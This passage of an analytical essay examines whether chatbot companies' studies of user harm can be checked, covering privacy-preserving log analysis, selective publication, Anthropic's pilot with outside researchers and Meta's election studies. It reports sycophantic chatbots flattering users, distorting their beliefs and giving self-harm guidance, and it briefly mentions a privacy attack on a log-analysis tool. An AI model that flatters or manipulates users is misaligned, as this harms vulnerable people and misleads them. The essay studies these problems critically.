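| 270 (signs of distorted action) | 5% | 210% |
| 1,140 (severe reality distortion potential) | 1.2% | 50% |
| 5,000 | 0.3% | 11% |

The noise needed to protect single conversations would be a minor problem for Sharma and colleagues' main rates, and much smaller than their classifier's possible errors. Protecting whole people requires much more noise if the company counts conversations. If it counts people instead, as OpenAI did in its weekly figures, each person changes the total by at most one, and the typical error is again 14.

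The noise also grows with the number of questions. If a company divided an ε of 0.1 equally among 100 counts of the same conversations, the typical error on each count would be about 1,400. Differential privacy therefore suits a few questions chosen in advance and makes it hard to explore the data for unexpected behaviour.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system, developed at Google, that is meant to let people explore conversation logs while protecting users' privacy. The system groups conversations using a differentially private method and adds noise to the size of each group. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes a summary from the most common keywords without seeing any conversations.

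Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Anthropic's tool on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. With the weakest privacy setting, Urania's summaries covered 72% of the topics the simplified tool found. With the strictest, they covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting was far looser than the one in the example above, because its ε values add up to about 5.

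The first step towards stricter privacy reduced the number of summaries by only 11%, but cut topic coverage from 72% to 46%. The researchers suspect that the method was excluding certain kinds of conversation, but they couldn't tell which. The noise added to protect privacy can also make an empty group look large enough to publish. The system then gives the group random keywords, and the resulting summary describes conversations that never took place.

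When language models compared individual summaries, they chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak reassurance, because comparing two summaries can't reveal that a topic is missing from the whole collection. When models scored the summaries separately, both systems' summaries averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

Urania gave better protection against the attack in *CLIOPATRA* than the copy of Anthropic's system did. With ε at 25, between 15% and 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the models used, compared with 100% for the copy. With ε at 50, the attack was again fully reliable against one family of models. Urania also protects only single conversations, and Liu and colleagues leave protecting all of a person's conversations together as an open problem.

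Google has since used the system on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to requests for images from Nano Banana, Google's image generator. The method works well for finding broad trends in what people ask for, but often not for studying manipulation, where researchers may need to know whether several features occur together, such as a lonely user, a flattering reply and a decision to leave a partner. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method, notes that earlier methods mostly publish counts for one feature at a time. Separate counts of lonely users and flattering replies don't show how many lonely users got flattering replies.

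### People already read some chats

People do read some users' conversations, even though researchers lack access to them. Cox (2026) reported in 404 Media's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes including whole conversations. The contractors summarise what the user wants, then rate and criticise possible replies, partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. They don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the user lives. OpenAI says it first filters the chats for personal information, but acknowledges that the filter can miss some. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

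The companies let people read some chats to improve a product but severely restrict reading for research on its effects. The risks differ, because a contractor working on the product sees scattered conversations and publishes nothing, whereas a researcher may want someone's full history and may publish findings about it. But checking whether a classifier labeled a single chat correctly requires no more access than the contractors have.

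That isn't a reason to let more people read chats without users' permission. Some of the users whose prompts Cox saw had asked ChatGPT to keep the contents to itself, so they probably didn't expect a human to read them.

### Asking permission

A company could ask a random sample of users for permission to link their chats to later surveys. Anthropic already does something similar with participants in its research interviews. It says it may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, and compare answers from those who take part more than once. With permission to use the chats themselves, researchers could follow Ruth from her first complaint about Daniel until she moved out.

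As with donated chats, people who agree will differ from people who refuse. But the company could estimate part of this bias by running the same classifiers on both groups and publishing only totals. If signs of attachment were twice as common among those who refused, readers would know that the linked study understated the problem. Asking for permission before any harm occurred would also help, since people who had been harmed might be unusually keen or reluctant to take part.

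For questions that require reading conversations, a company could set up a *secure research room*, a computer system in which approved people can examine records but can't copy them. Staff would check every result before release. Government statistics offices use similar arrangements for tax and health records, and Anthropic already has a restricted environment for raw conversations. Researchers who read 300 randomly chosen chats of the roughly 1,140 flagged as severe could estimate what share were flagged correctly to within about six percentage points. They could also examine a behaviour that occurred only ten times and publish a general description of it.

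A research room would still require trust in the people admitted to it. Ruth's permission wouldn't cover Daniel, so researchers would have to protect his privacy even if she waived hers.

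## Which findings are published, and who decides?

Even where privacy rules allow a study of how a chatbot affects its users, the company decides whether to run it and who sees the results. The company may never look for an effect, or may look and not publish the result. It may also publish only some of the outcomes it measured, or give too little detail for anyone to check a result.

### Not looking

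In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that two years later OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and, because the law required it, child exploitation material.

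OpenAI already knew something about its users' emotions by then. It had run classifiers for emotional cues on millions of conversations for its study with MIT, and published the results in March 2025 in *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*. The classifiers counted cues such as pet names and requests for comfort, which is very different from finding people in danger. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but this was not yet part of its process for approving new models.

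Staff had reason to look for such people. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how its language model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

If OpenAI had announced in early 2025 that it had seen no rise in distress among its users, the statement would have been worthless as evidence, because the company had not yet begun searching for conversations about suicide and self-harm. It now searches for them, but how much it finds will depend partly on how many people it employs to look. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with millions of messages.

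### How honest results can mislead

Suppose a company makes ten changes to its chatbot and A/B tests each one. A few weeks later, it asks users in both groups whether they regret a decision they discussed with the chatbot. The company runs every test honestly, but publishes only the five in which regret fell.

| Tests | Change in the share of users with regrets, in percentage points | Average |
|---|---|---|
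| Published | −0.5, −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Unpublished | +0.1, +0.2, +0.3, +0.4, +0.5 | +0.3 |
| All ten | | 0 |

Someone who reads only the five published tests will think that the changes reduced regret by 0.3 points on average, when their average effect was zero. Rechecking the tests wouldn't correct this impression, because there is nothing wrong with them.

Combining the published results makes the problem worse. If each of the ten results has a standard error of 0.3 points, none is statistically significant by itself. But a careful reader who pooled the five published ones would get a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.56 points for the fall in regret. Because this interval excludes zero, it would look like proof that the chatbot was improving.

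Successes may be published more often than failures even if nobody intends it. A team may be keener to write up a success, and the company's lawyers may take longer to review a failure.

Something similar happened with antidepressants. In 2008 Turner and colleagues compared medical journals with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had judged 38 of 74 trials to be positive. Journals had published 37 of those 38. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only three were published as not positive. Turner's team could find the missing trials because drug companies had submitted them to the FDA, whereas outsiders have no such list of the tests that chatbot companies run.

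### The study Meta stopped

In the most serious allegation about withheld research, lawyers for US school districts suing Meta and other social media companies claimed in November 2025 that Meta had shut down a study because it found harm. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes the internal documents they quoted. In the study, called Project Mercury, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to find out what happened when people stopped using Facebook. People who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

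The plaintiffs allege that Meta then called off further work and told staff that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. One staff researcher allegedly wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another worried that keeping quiet would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes.

Meta says that it stopped the study because the method was flawed and that the plaintiffs rely on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". It also denies suppressing the findings, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta defends itself against discontinued report showing harm from Facebook and Instagram* (2025).

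Meta and the plaintiffs agree that Meta ran the study and stopped it, but they disagree about why it stopped. The underlying documents were not public when the plaintiffs made the claim. Meta had asked the court to strike them, and said it objected to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal. Meta's settlement with state attorneys general in August 2026 doesn't resolve the disagreement. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta admitted no wrongdoing and that the school districts' claims continue.

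Meta's objection to the method could be reasonable. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and anyone who has read that it causes depression may report feeling better because they expect to. But Meta could have published the results with that caveat or run a better study, so the flaw doesn't explain why it abandoned the subject, if the plaintiffs are right that it did.

The plaintiffs also overreach when they contrast the study with Meta's statement to Congress that it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. A week-long study of Facebook users would not have answered that question unless it included many teenage girls. Morris reports in *Allegations against Meta* that well-being was only one of the project's intended subjects, along with polarisation, news habits and daily social interactions.

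Project Mercury isn't evidence that chatbots harm or manipulate anyone, but a chatbot company could easily run the same experiment by asking a random half of its users to stop for a week. This would supply the group without a chatbot that OpenAI and MIT's trial lacked. If a company had already done this and disliked the result, outsiders probably wouldn't know, since they learned about Project Mercury only some five years later, through a lawsuit.

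### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, WIRED reported complaints that OpenAI was holding back research on the economic harms of AI. According to eWeek's summary of the story, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September. In his farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member of the team had left. Unnamed sources said OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing research on downsides such as job losses, and preferred positive findings like its estimate that AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

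OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff he didn't want OpenAI to avoid hard subjects, but said that because the company was putting AI into the world, it was "expected to take agency for the outcomes".

This is weaker evidence than the allegation against Meta, because eWeek's account doesn't identify a finding that OpenAI blocked. But Cunningham was on the team, so his complaint is good evidence that at least one researcher felt pressure. OpenAI's reply doesn't really answer his complaint, since a growing team can publish more papers and still hold back the unwelcome ones. Kwon's message could mean that researchers should propose solutions along with problems, or that they should consider the company's interests before publishing.

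How a company decides whether to publish research on jobs may also be a poor guide to how it decides on research about manipulation. OpenAI can retrain a model that flatters people and publish the improvement, but it can't do much about a finding that AI puts people out of work. On the other hand, a finding that ChatGPT had manipulated its users would be much more useful to someone suing the company than a finding about jobs.

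### Half a result

A company can publish one result of a test and omit another. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but not that they came back more often. The public learned that from employees who spoke to the New York Times. The increase in return visits is the more important result for studying influence because it concerns what people did.

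The same account says that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that OpenAI has no evidence that memory broadly increases it. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this claim. "No evidence" could mean that a large test found no broad increase, or that nobody ran one.

It could also mean that the test was too small. Suppose 5% of replies are sycophantic without memory and 7% with it. A test on 1,000 replies of each kind would miss the difference about half the time, and the company could then truthfully report finding no significant increase. If it also published the sample size and a confidence interval, readers would see how large an increase the test could have missed.

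Reports on safety features need similar detail. *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a former Meta data scientist told a jury the company had rejected a proposal to turn on Instagram's break reminder by default because of the effect on its core metrics. OpenAI now suggests breaks during long ChatGPT sessions, but we can learn little from this about dependence unless we know how many people take them.

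### Companies also publish bad news

Much of the evidence about chatbots comes from unflattering results that companies published themselves. Anthropic reported that Claude was sycophantic in a quarter of conversations seeking relationship advice. Two of its researchers helped show that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs or actions. OpenAI explained at length why it had released a model that it should have held back, and published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning.

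Some of these disclosures are weaker evidence of openness than others. OpenAI wrote about GPT-4o after users had publicly mocked the model for days, so the company could hardly have stayed silent. It published its figures on distress two months after being sued by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT before killing himself.

Both companies also tend to publish a problem together with a fix. OpenAI's figures on distress came with an estimate of how much ChatGPT's replies had improved, and Anthropic's study of personal guidance came with a less sycophantic model. This is sensible, but the companies may take longer to publish problems they haven't fixed. The study by Sharma and colleagues is the best counterexample, because it reported harm that Anthropic had not solved, and Anthropic published it without being forced to by a public scandal.

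A company that markets itself as careful can also benefit from publishing worrying results, so readers should check those as closely as the reassuring ones. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would benefit the company, after its chief executive warned that AI could eliminate many office jobs. eWeek's report of the accusation includes no evidence that any finding was exaggerated.

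### The risk of having measured a harm

A company that wants a better product has good reason to study manipulation, but it can use the findings without publishing them. It may also have reasons to avoid such studies. GPT-5 was safer but less popular with some users, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that his message linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A study showing that some of that growth came from dependence would have been awkward for the company.

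Lawsuits give companies a stronger reason to withhold findings. EPIC, a privacy group, says that the states' case against Meta relied heavily on the company's own research and messages, which the states obtained through the courts. Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion, though about $5 billion of that depends on its rivals accepting similar terms. Chatbot companies now face similar cases. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) reports the states' claims that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations.

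Courts can demand a company's research whether or not it has been published, so the legal risk comes mostly from measuring a harm, and hiding the result may add to it. A New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled users about the safety of its platform, and Northeastern University reports that the company was ordered to pay $375 million. A cautious lawyer might conclude that not running the study is safest. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* describes growing concern that companies will cut back sensitive research for this reason, but this is a prediction about chatbot companies, not evidence that they have done so.

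A company can't rely on not having looked for a problem as a defence, because its staff may have noticed it anyway. Krueger told the Times that some of the harm to chatbot users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

Companies also fear that people will misuse what they publish. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports a senior Meta analyst's testimony that a famous leak had shown him how people misinterpret such research. His concern is reasonable, since someone could easily turn OpenAI's estimate of users with signs of psychosis into a claim that ChatGPT had made them all psychotic. But that mistake is easier to correct when a company publishes the full study, with its method and comparison group, than when a slide leaks. Plaintiffs' lawyers also choose which documents to quote, and they have every reason to choose the worst ones.

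### Who has published what

The table covers findings that large developers have published from records of their own users.

| Company | Published findings | What those publications leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | How often Claude flatters people or could distort their beliefs, values or actions; how users rate those conversations | A/B tests; what users did afterwards |
| OpenAI | Share of users in distress or strongly attached; emotional use of ChatGPT, alongside a trial with MIT; relative falls in sycophancy | How often ChatGPT responds badly in ordinary use; the numbers from the GPT-4o test |
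| Google | What people ask its image generator to make | Influence on users of its chatbot |
| Microsoft | Which work tasks people bring to its chatbot | Influence on beliefs and relationships |
| Meta | Experiments on voting and emotion among Facebook users, published in 2012 and 2014 | Its AI chatbot |

Google DeepMind has also published large experiments on AI manipulation, but they used recruited volunteers. The table does not include xAI, Character.AI or the Chinese developers, and confirming that they have published nothing would require a systematic search.

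Most of the evidence on influence from real chatbot use has therefore come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both make general-purpose assistants. The figures on companion apps' manipulative goodbyes came from academics who tested the apps themselves. The table does not show that Claude and ChatGPT are the most manipulative products. A company that publishes a 25% rate of sycophancy looks worse than one that publishes nothing, which gives companies another reason to withhold their findings.

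### Registering tests and requiring reports

One remedy is for a company to register each test before it begins, by giving an outside body a dated plan that states what it will measure, in how many people and for how long. If a public register had listed all ten tests in the invented example, readers would have known that five results were missing. Readers could also see when a company had measured return visits but reported only ratings.

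Companies run many A/B tests, and publishing the test plans would show competitors what they were working on. The register could cover only tests that measure things like dependence, distress or changed beliefs, and keep each plan sealed for a year. That would be workable, but a company could avoid registering a test by not measuring those things.

Registration is also less useful for studies of existing logs, because analysts can look at the data before they write the plan. And they can't plan analyses of behaviour they don't expect, such as people taking career instructions from Claude's tarot readings. They should still publish such discoveries, labelled as exploratory.

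Only a duty to measure outcomes would deal with companies that don't look for them. A law could require every chatbot company above a certain size to estimate a fixed list of outcomes each year and publish the results with sample sizes and classifier error rates. The duty should depend on the number of users, because a duty that began only when a company learned of a harm would give companies a reason not to look for harms. OpenAI's investigators were already searching for child exploitation material at a time when they weren't searching for distress, which suggests that legal duties affect what companies look for.

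Under such a law, companies might train their models to do well on the listed outcomes, and a fixed list would miss new kinds of manipulation. The law would still bind companies more firmly than a voluntary promise. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would announce even subtle changes to its models and explain their known limitations, but outsiders can't tell whether it leaves any out.

The duty would also have to be to the public. Under Meta's settlement, an independent auditor gets access to raw data and internal documents and can report concerns to the states. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public is unlikely to see the data. The settlement also creates a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, according to Scientific American. The foundation's researchers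 could publish findings that the auditor can't, if Meta gives them the data.

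## Can outsiders check what companies report?

Outside researchers who study chatbots can usually publish what they like but see very little of the data, which is the opposite of the auditor's problem in Meta's settlement. How much they can check depends on what the company lets them do.

### What each kind of access can verify

Readers who have only a company's report can still check whether its conclusions follow from its figures. For example, Anthropic's summary of the study by Sharma and colleagues reports that potentially disempowering conversations are becoming more common, but readers of the paper can see that the rise was only in feedback data. They can't tell from either document whether Claude labelled the conversations correctly.

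Researchers who can query aggregated data themselves could run Sharma and colleagues' published prompts on a new sample. Similar rates would show that Anthropic hadn't picked an unusual week, but both sets of labels could still contain the same mistakes. Someone has to read chats to find those mistakes. To learn whether the chatbot changed what people did, someone usually has to give different users different versions of it.

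| What outsiders can do | What they can verify | What they must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Read the company's report | Whether the conclusions follow from the figures | The sample, the labels and anything left out |
| Put their own questions to aggregated data | Whether a reported pattern reappears in a new sample or with different wording | The labels, and so the true rate (rung 2) |
| Read raw chats | What the AI wrote, how often, and how users replied (rungs 1 to 3) | That the company supplied a fair sample |
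| Randomise what users receive | Whether the change affected the outcomes they measured (rung 4) | That each group got the version the company described |

Someone with one kind of access doesn't necessarily have the kinds above it in the table. Academics randomised Facebook feeds in 2020 without holding the raw data, and lawyers suing OpenAI have won access to raw chats but can't run experiments. None of the four kinds of access reaches rung 5 unless researchers also find out how people's lives went and what they value.

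### How Anthropic's pilot worked

In August 2026, Anthropic published early results from three outside groups that had designed their own studies of how people use Claude. Anthropic (2026) believes this was the first time outside researchers had run public, independent studies on an AI company's usage data. The groups were the Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford, the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic chose groups it already knew and that had expertise it lacked.

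Each group wrote a list of questions for Claude to answer about every conversation. The groups tested their questions on WildChat, revised them, and gave them to Anthropic, which ran them on about 250,000 conversations per group from April and May 2026. Anthropic used separate samples from Claude.ai for Stanford and Oxford. METR's sample came from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and covered the weeks before and after a model release so that METR could compare the two periods. The researchers received counts and descriptions of clusters, but not the conversations themselves.

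The contracts limited Anthropic's review to users' privacy, information that could help people break its usage policies, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The groups could publish findings that embarrassed the company. Anthropic asked for some corrections to the drafts, and says these concerned how the groups described its tool.

Anthropic also had influence before there were results to publish. According to its appendix, its staff helped the groups rewrite their questions, and its lawyers reviewed the final versions. The company says it assessed legal risk but didn't steer anyone away from unflattering results. That distinction could be hard to maintain in research on manipulation. A question about how often Claude encourages people to leave their partners might produce evidence for a lawsuit, so a lawyer could object to it on purely legal grounds.

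Staff then read every cluster description before releasing it. They altered or removed 1.9% of Stanford's clusters, 3.3% of Oxford's and 1.8% of METR's, and told the researchers why. Anthropic says it cut descriptions of how people got around Claude's safeguards and passed on most other descriptions of misuse. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that bad wording had produced misleading clusters. Anthropic may well have been right, but Oxford couldn't check because it didn't have the chats.

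### What Stanford found

The Stanford paper, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, is the only full write-up among the three sources Anthropic lists, since Anthropic describes the other two as unfinished. One of its main findings is that people bring Claude important work. Claude rated 44% of tasks as "consequential", meaning they affected other people or were hard to undo, and another 12% as "high-stakes", such as legal filings.

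Anthropic's summary of this result says that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks. That is wrong, because the 56% leaves out the 34% of conversations that had no task to assess. The correct figure is about 37% of all conversations. A separate question in the same study supports this reading, since it found a high-stakes task in 7.8% of all conversations, which is close to 12% of the 66% that had a task to assess. The Stanford team makes a similar mistake when it says that Claude taught the user something in "67% of conversations". That is 67% of the 175,000 conversations in which someone was trying to learn, or 47% of the whole sample. Readers could catch both errors because Stanford and Anthropic published the counts.

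None of the study's 17 questions was about whether Claude had changed a user's mind. The closest ones were about how much control users kept. Claude judged that the human led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations, and that the AI did most or all of the work in 18%. Users more often reworked Claude's output than used it word for word. The Stanford team concludes that people mostly engage actively with AI rather than passively defer to it.

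This is weak evidence against manipulation. A classifier would probably classify Ruth's conversation as led by her, but the chatbot could still have convinced her that Daniel was gaslighting her.

The results for high-stakes tasks are hard to interpret without reading the chats. As tasks went from consequential to high-stakes, the share of conversations in which users mainly reworked Claude's output fell from 60% to 52%, and the share in which they mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%. The Stanford team says in its results that users scrutinise Claude's output most closely when the stakes are highest, but warns in its conclusion that the same change might mean human oversight is weakening where it matters most. Someone who asks Claude to explain a contract could be checking it or could be accepting whatever Claude says about it, and readers can't tell which from the counts alone.

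A similar problem affects the findings on "friction", which the team defines as anything that slows users down, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer. Friction occurred in about half of conversations, and users took steps to deal with it in 79% of those. When they challenged Claude's reasoning, Claude rated the outcome as productive 81.5% of the time. But "productive" includes any friction that led to clarification or learning. If Claude talked a user out of a sound objection, it might record that the user had learned something.

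For each question, the researchers checked Claude's labels against their own on only ten WildChat conversations. The two agreed just 56% of the time at first, so the researchers rewrote the questions until agreement on those ten reached 100%. This was a sensible way to improve the wording but a poor test of accuracy, because they were tuning the questions to the same examples. Even if Claude had labelled ten new conversations correctly, its error rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). The team acknowledges that it couldn't check any labels against Claude's own traffic, and warns that the results may not apply to other companies' chatbots or to AI agents that carry out longer tasks.

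The study's data include the overlap between each pair of questions, so researchers can see how often two features occur together, which separate counts don't show. A team studying influence could measure how often distressed users got flattering replies, but not how many of those users went on to announce a decision, because that would require the overlap of three questions.

### What Oxford and METR found

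Oxford's early results are closer to the subject of influence. The researchers found that how users seemed to feel correlated with how Claude behaved. Users were more positive when Claude was warm, pushed back when it refused or disagreed, and were more intellectually engaged when it was eccentric. Moods such as absorption and frustration also occurred together in much the same way as in a separate study of people browsing the web.

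The first result could mean that Claude's warmth cheers people up, that cheerful people get warmer replies, or both. It is also uncertain because the same model judged both the user's mood and Claude's tone from a single transcript, and the accuracy figures that Anthropic published for the tool in 2024 don't cover questions about users' emotions. The result is a good reason to run an experiment that varies Claude's warmth, perhaps modeled on OpenAI and MIT's trial of different voices.

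METR studied how much time Claude Code saves programmers. It had Claude estimate from the transcript how long the work would have taken without AI, then compared that with the time it actually took. Early results suggest that newer models save more time.

A language model's estimate of how long work would have taken without AI deserves suspicion, but METR was able to compare Claude's estimates with the times developers had taken on certain tasks in an earlier study, and the two correlated. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which used a similar method on seven of its own staff, had only 34 known times for this check. It also notes that transcripts leave out the work people do without AI, and that people are usually faster than average at the tasks they specialise in, so the method probably exaggerates the savings.

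Researchers couldn't easily extend this method to Ruth. Claude could read her chat and guess whether she would have left Daniel anyway, but there is no record of what similar people decided without a chatbot, so nobody could check how good the guess was.

### Did the pilot check anything Anthropic had reported?

The outside groups checked very little of what Anthropic had reported, and none repeated its measurements of sycophancy or disempowerment potential. METR's study comes closest to a check because it overlaps with Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an in-house analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. METR's conclusions will be more informative if they differ from Anthropic's than if they agree, because both studies rely on Claude's judgement and on samples that Anthropic drew.

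The pilot did show that outsiders will ask questions Anthropic hadn't asked, and that Anthropic will let them publish the answers. It took about six months, from the first agreements in February to publication in August. Anthropic calls the process slow and expensive by its own standards and hasn't decided how far to expand it. Privacy is another obstacle, since Annamalai and colleagues dispute that the accompanying audit was adequate.

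So far, only people who work for or with Anthropic have tested the sycophancy and disempowerment rates on Claude's traffic. A useful next step would be for an outside group to rerun the classifiers on a new sample, with permission to read some of the flagged chats.

### The Facebook and Instagram election studies

Meta went further than Anthropic by letting academics design experiments on its users. Before the 2020 US election, Facebook (2020), as the company was then called, promised that the researchers would get participants' explicit consent, register their plans in advance and publish in journals anyone could read. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, the academics chose the questions and designs. Meta could reject a design only if it was illegal, threatened privacy or wasn't feasible.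 The academic lead authors had final control over the papers' content.

In an experiment for *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual algorithm-ranked feed. The newest-first group spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. But changing people's feeds didn't make them less polarised, as Meta emphasised in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

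A later paper from the project, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), reports an experiment that cut the content people saw from untrustworthy sources by about 70%. The cut had no measurable effect on their attitudes either. The paper also uses data on all active American adults on the two platforms to show that the average user saw little of this content, while a small group saw a lot.

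The experiments are rung 4 evidence, and no analysis of logs could have replaced them. They measured what people believed as well as what they clicked on. If the researchers had measured only time spent, they would have found a large effect and might have assumed that beliefs changed too. But the experiments lasted only about three months, during a bitter election campaign. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin who observed the project, thinks an election is when researchers are least likely to see polarisation fall. Munger (2025), in *What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?*, sees a tension between precise estimates like these and knowledge that applies more broadly.

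### "Independence by permission"

Facebook had invited Wagner to watch the project and comment publicly. He sat in on 350 online meetings, spent more than 500 hours observing and conducted 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but shouldn't be a model for others, because the academics had only "independence by permission".

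Wagner's reasons apply to chatbot companies too. The academics took no money from Meta, but Meta paid for the study. They could inspect code and watch Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen, but couldn't analyse individual users' raw data themselves. Some of the academics wanted to invent new features that might reduce polarisation, but Meta refused.

The outside researchers also had to know what to ask for. Former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. One team asked for data on who follows whom and didn't get it. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used a different kind of network data, which another team was using. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld information or the two sides had misunderstood each other. A team studying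 ChatGPT could have the same trouble if it didn't know which A/B tests OpenAI had run.

Meta also influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the feed experiments, which they expected to show small effects. There were innocent reasons to start there, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. But the early headlines favoured Facebook, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, said the papers added to research finding little evidence that Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went beyond what the papers found.

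### The control group that changed

Guess and colleagues ran their experiment from 24 September to 23 December 2020. Around the election, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking, partly to make false claims of voter fraud less visible. Because the comparison group used the ranked feed, its feed changed during the study, but the paper didn't report the changes.

In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the consequences using another dataset that Meta shared. They found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around the time of the changes. Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the newest-first feed.

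As a rough calculation, suppose untrustworthy content made up 100 units of the newest-first feed, and therefore about 59 units of the ranked feed. If the emergency changes had cut the ranked feed's figure by 24%, without them it would have been about 78. The ranked feed would then have shown 22% less untrustworthy content than the newest-first feed, not 41% less. This probably overstates the correction, because the experiment began weeks before the changes did. The two studies also defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues point out that a surge in misinformation after the election could have hidden part of the drop.

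The random assignment still worked, so Guess and colleagues correctly estimated the difference between the two feeds that people got that autumn. But Facebook's ranking may not have the same effect in an ordinary month. In their reply, Guess and colleagues agreed that their results concern the algorithm in use at the time, and said that their conclusions stand.

Meta said it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Wagner confirmed that Facebook had announced them publicly, but said the researchers hadn't discussed them much. So this looks more like a failure to connect a public fact to the study than like concealment. Bagchi and colleagues have a more serious worry, that a company that knows it is being studied could change its algorithm to look better, and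 nobody requires it to register such changes.

Chatbots change even more often. In late April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's model or its instructions three times within about a week. Outsiders comparing ChatGPT with another chatbot during that week would have been testing more than one version of it. Researchers would need a dated record of every change to the model, its instructions and its safety filters. For a fair comparison, the company would also have to keep one version unchanged until the experiment ended.

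The two projects compare as follows.

| | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Anthropic's pilot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | US academics already connected with an earlier data-sharing project | Three groups Anthropic already knew |
| Who paid to collect the data | Meta | Anthropic |
| Raw user data | No | No |
| Random assignment | Yes | No |
| Surveys of the same users | Yes | No |
| Outside scrutiny of the process | An observer with access to meetings and documents | A privacy audit |
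| Time to first papers | About three years | About six months |

When a result about a chatbot takes three years to arrive, the company will have retired the model by then, and the model's successor may influence people differently.

### Can regulators and courts demand the data?

A company can also end a voluntary programme at any time. Shortly before the 2024 election, US Senator Markey (2024) wrote to Meta that it appeared to have pulled back from this kind of research. Just Security's *The Meta Studies* argues that the project shows why governments should require disclosure.

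The European Union has the most ambitious law of this kind. Article 40 of its Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms and search engines to study risks such as harm to elections and mental well-being. A national regulator vets each request. The detailed rules, which took effect in October 2025, give A/B test results as an example of data researchers can request. That could reveal some of the tests companies don't publish. Researchers must make their findings public, which most other routes don't require.

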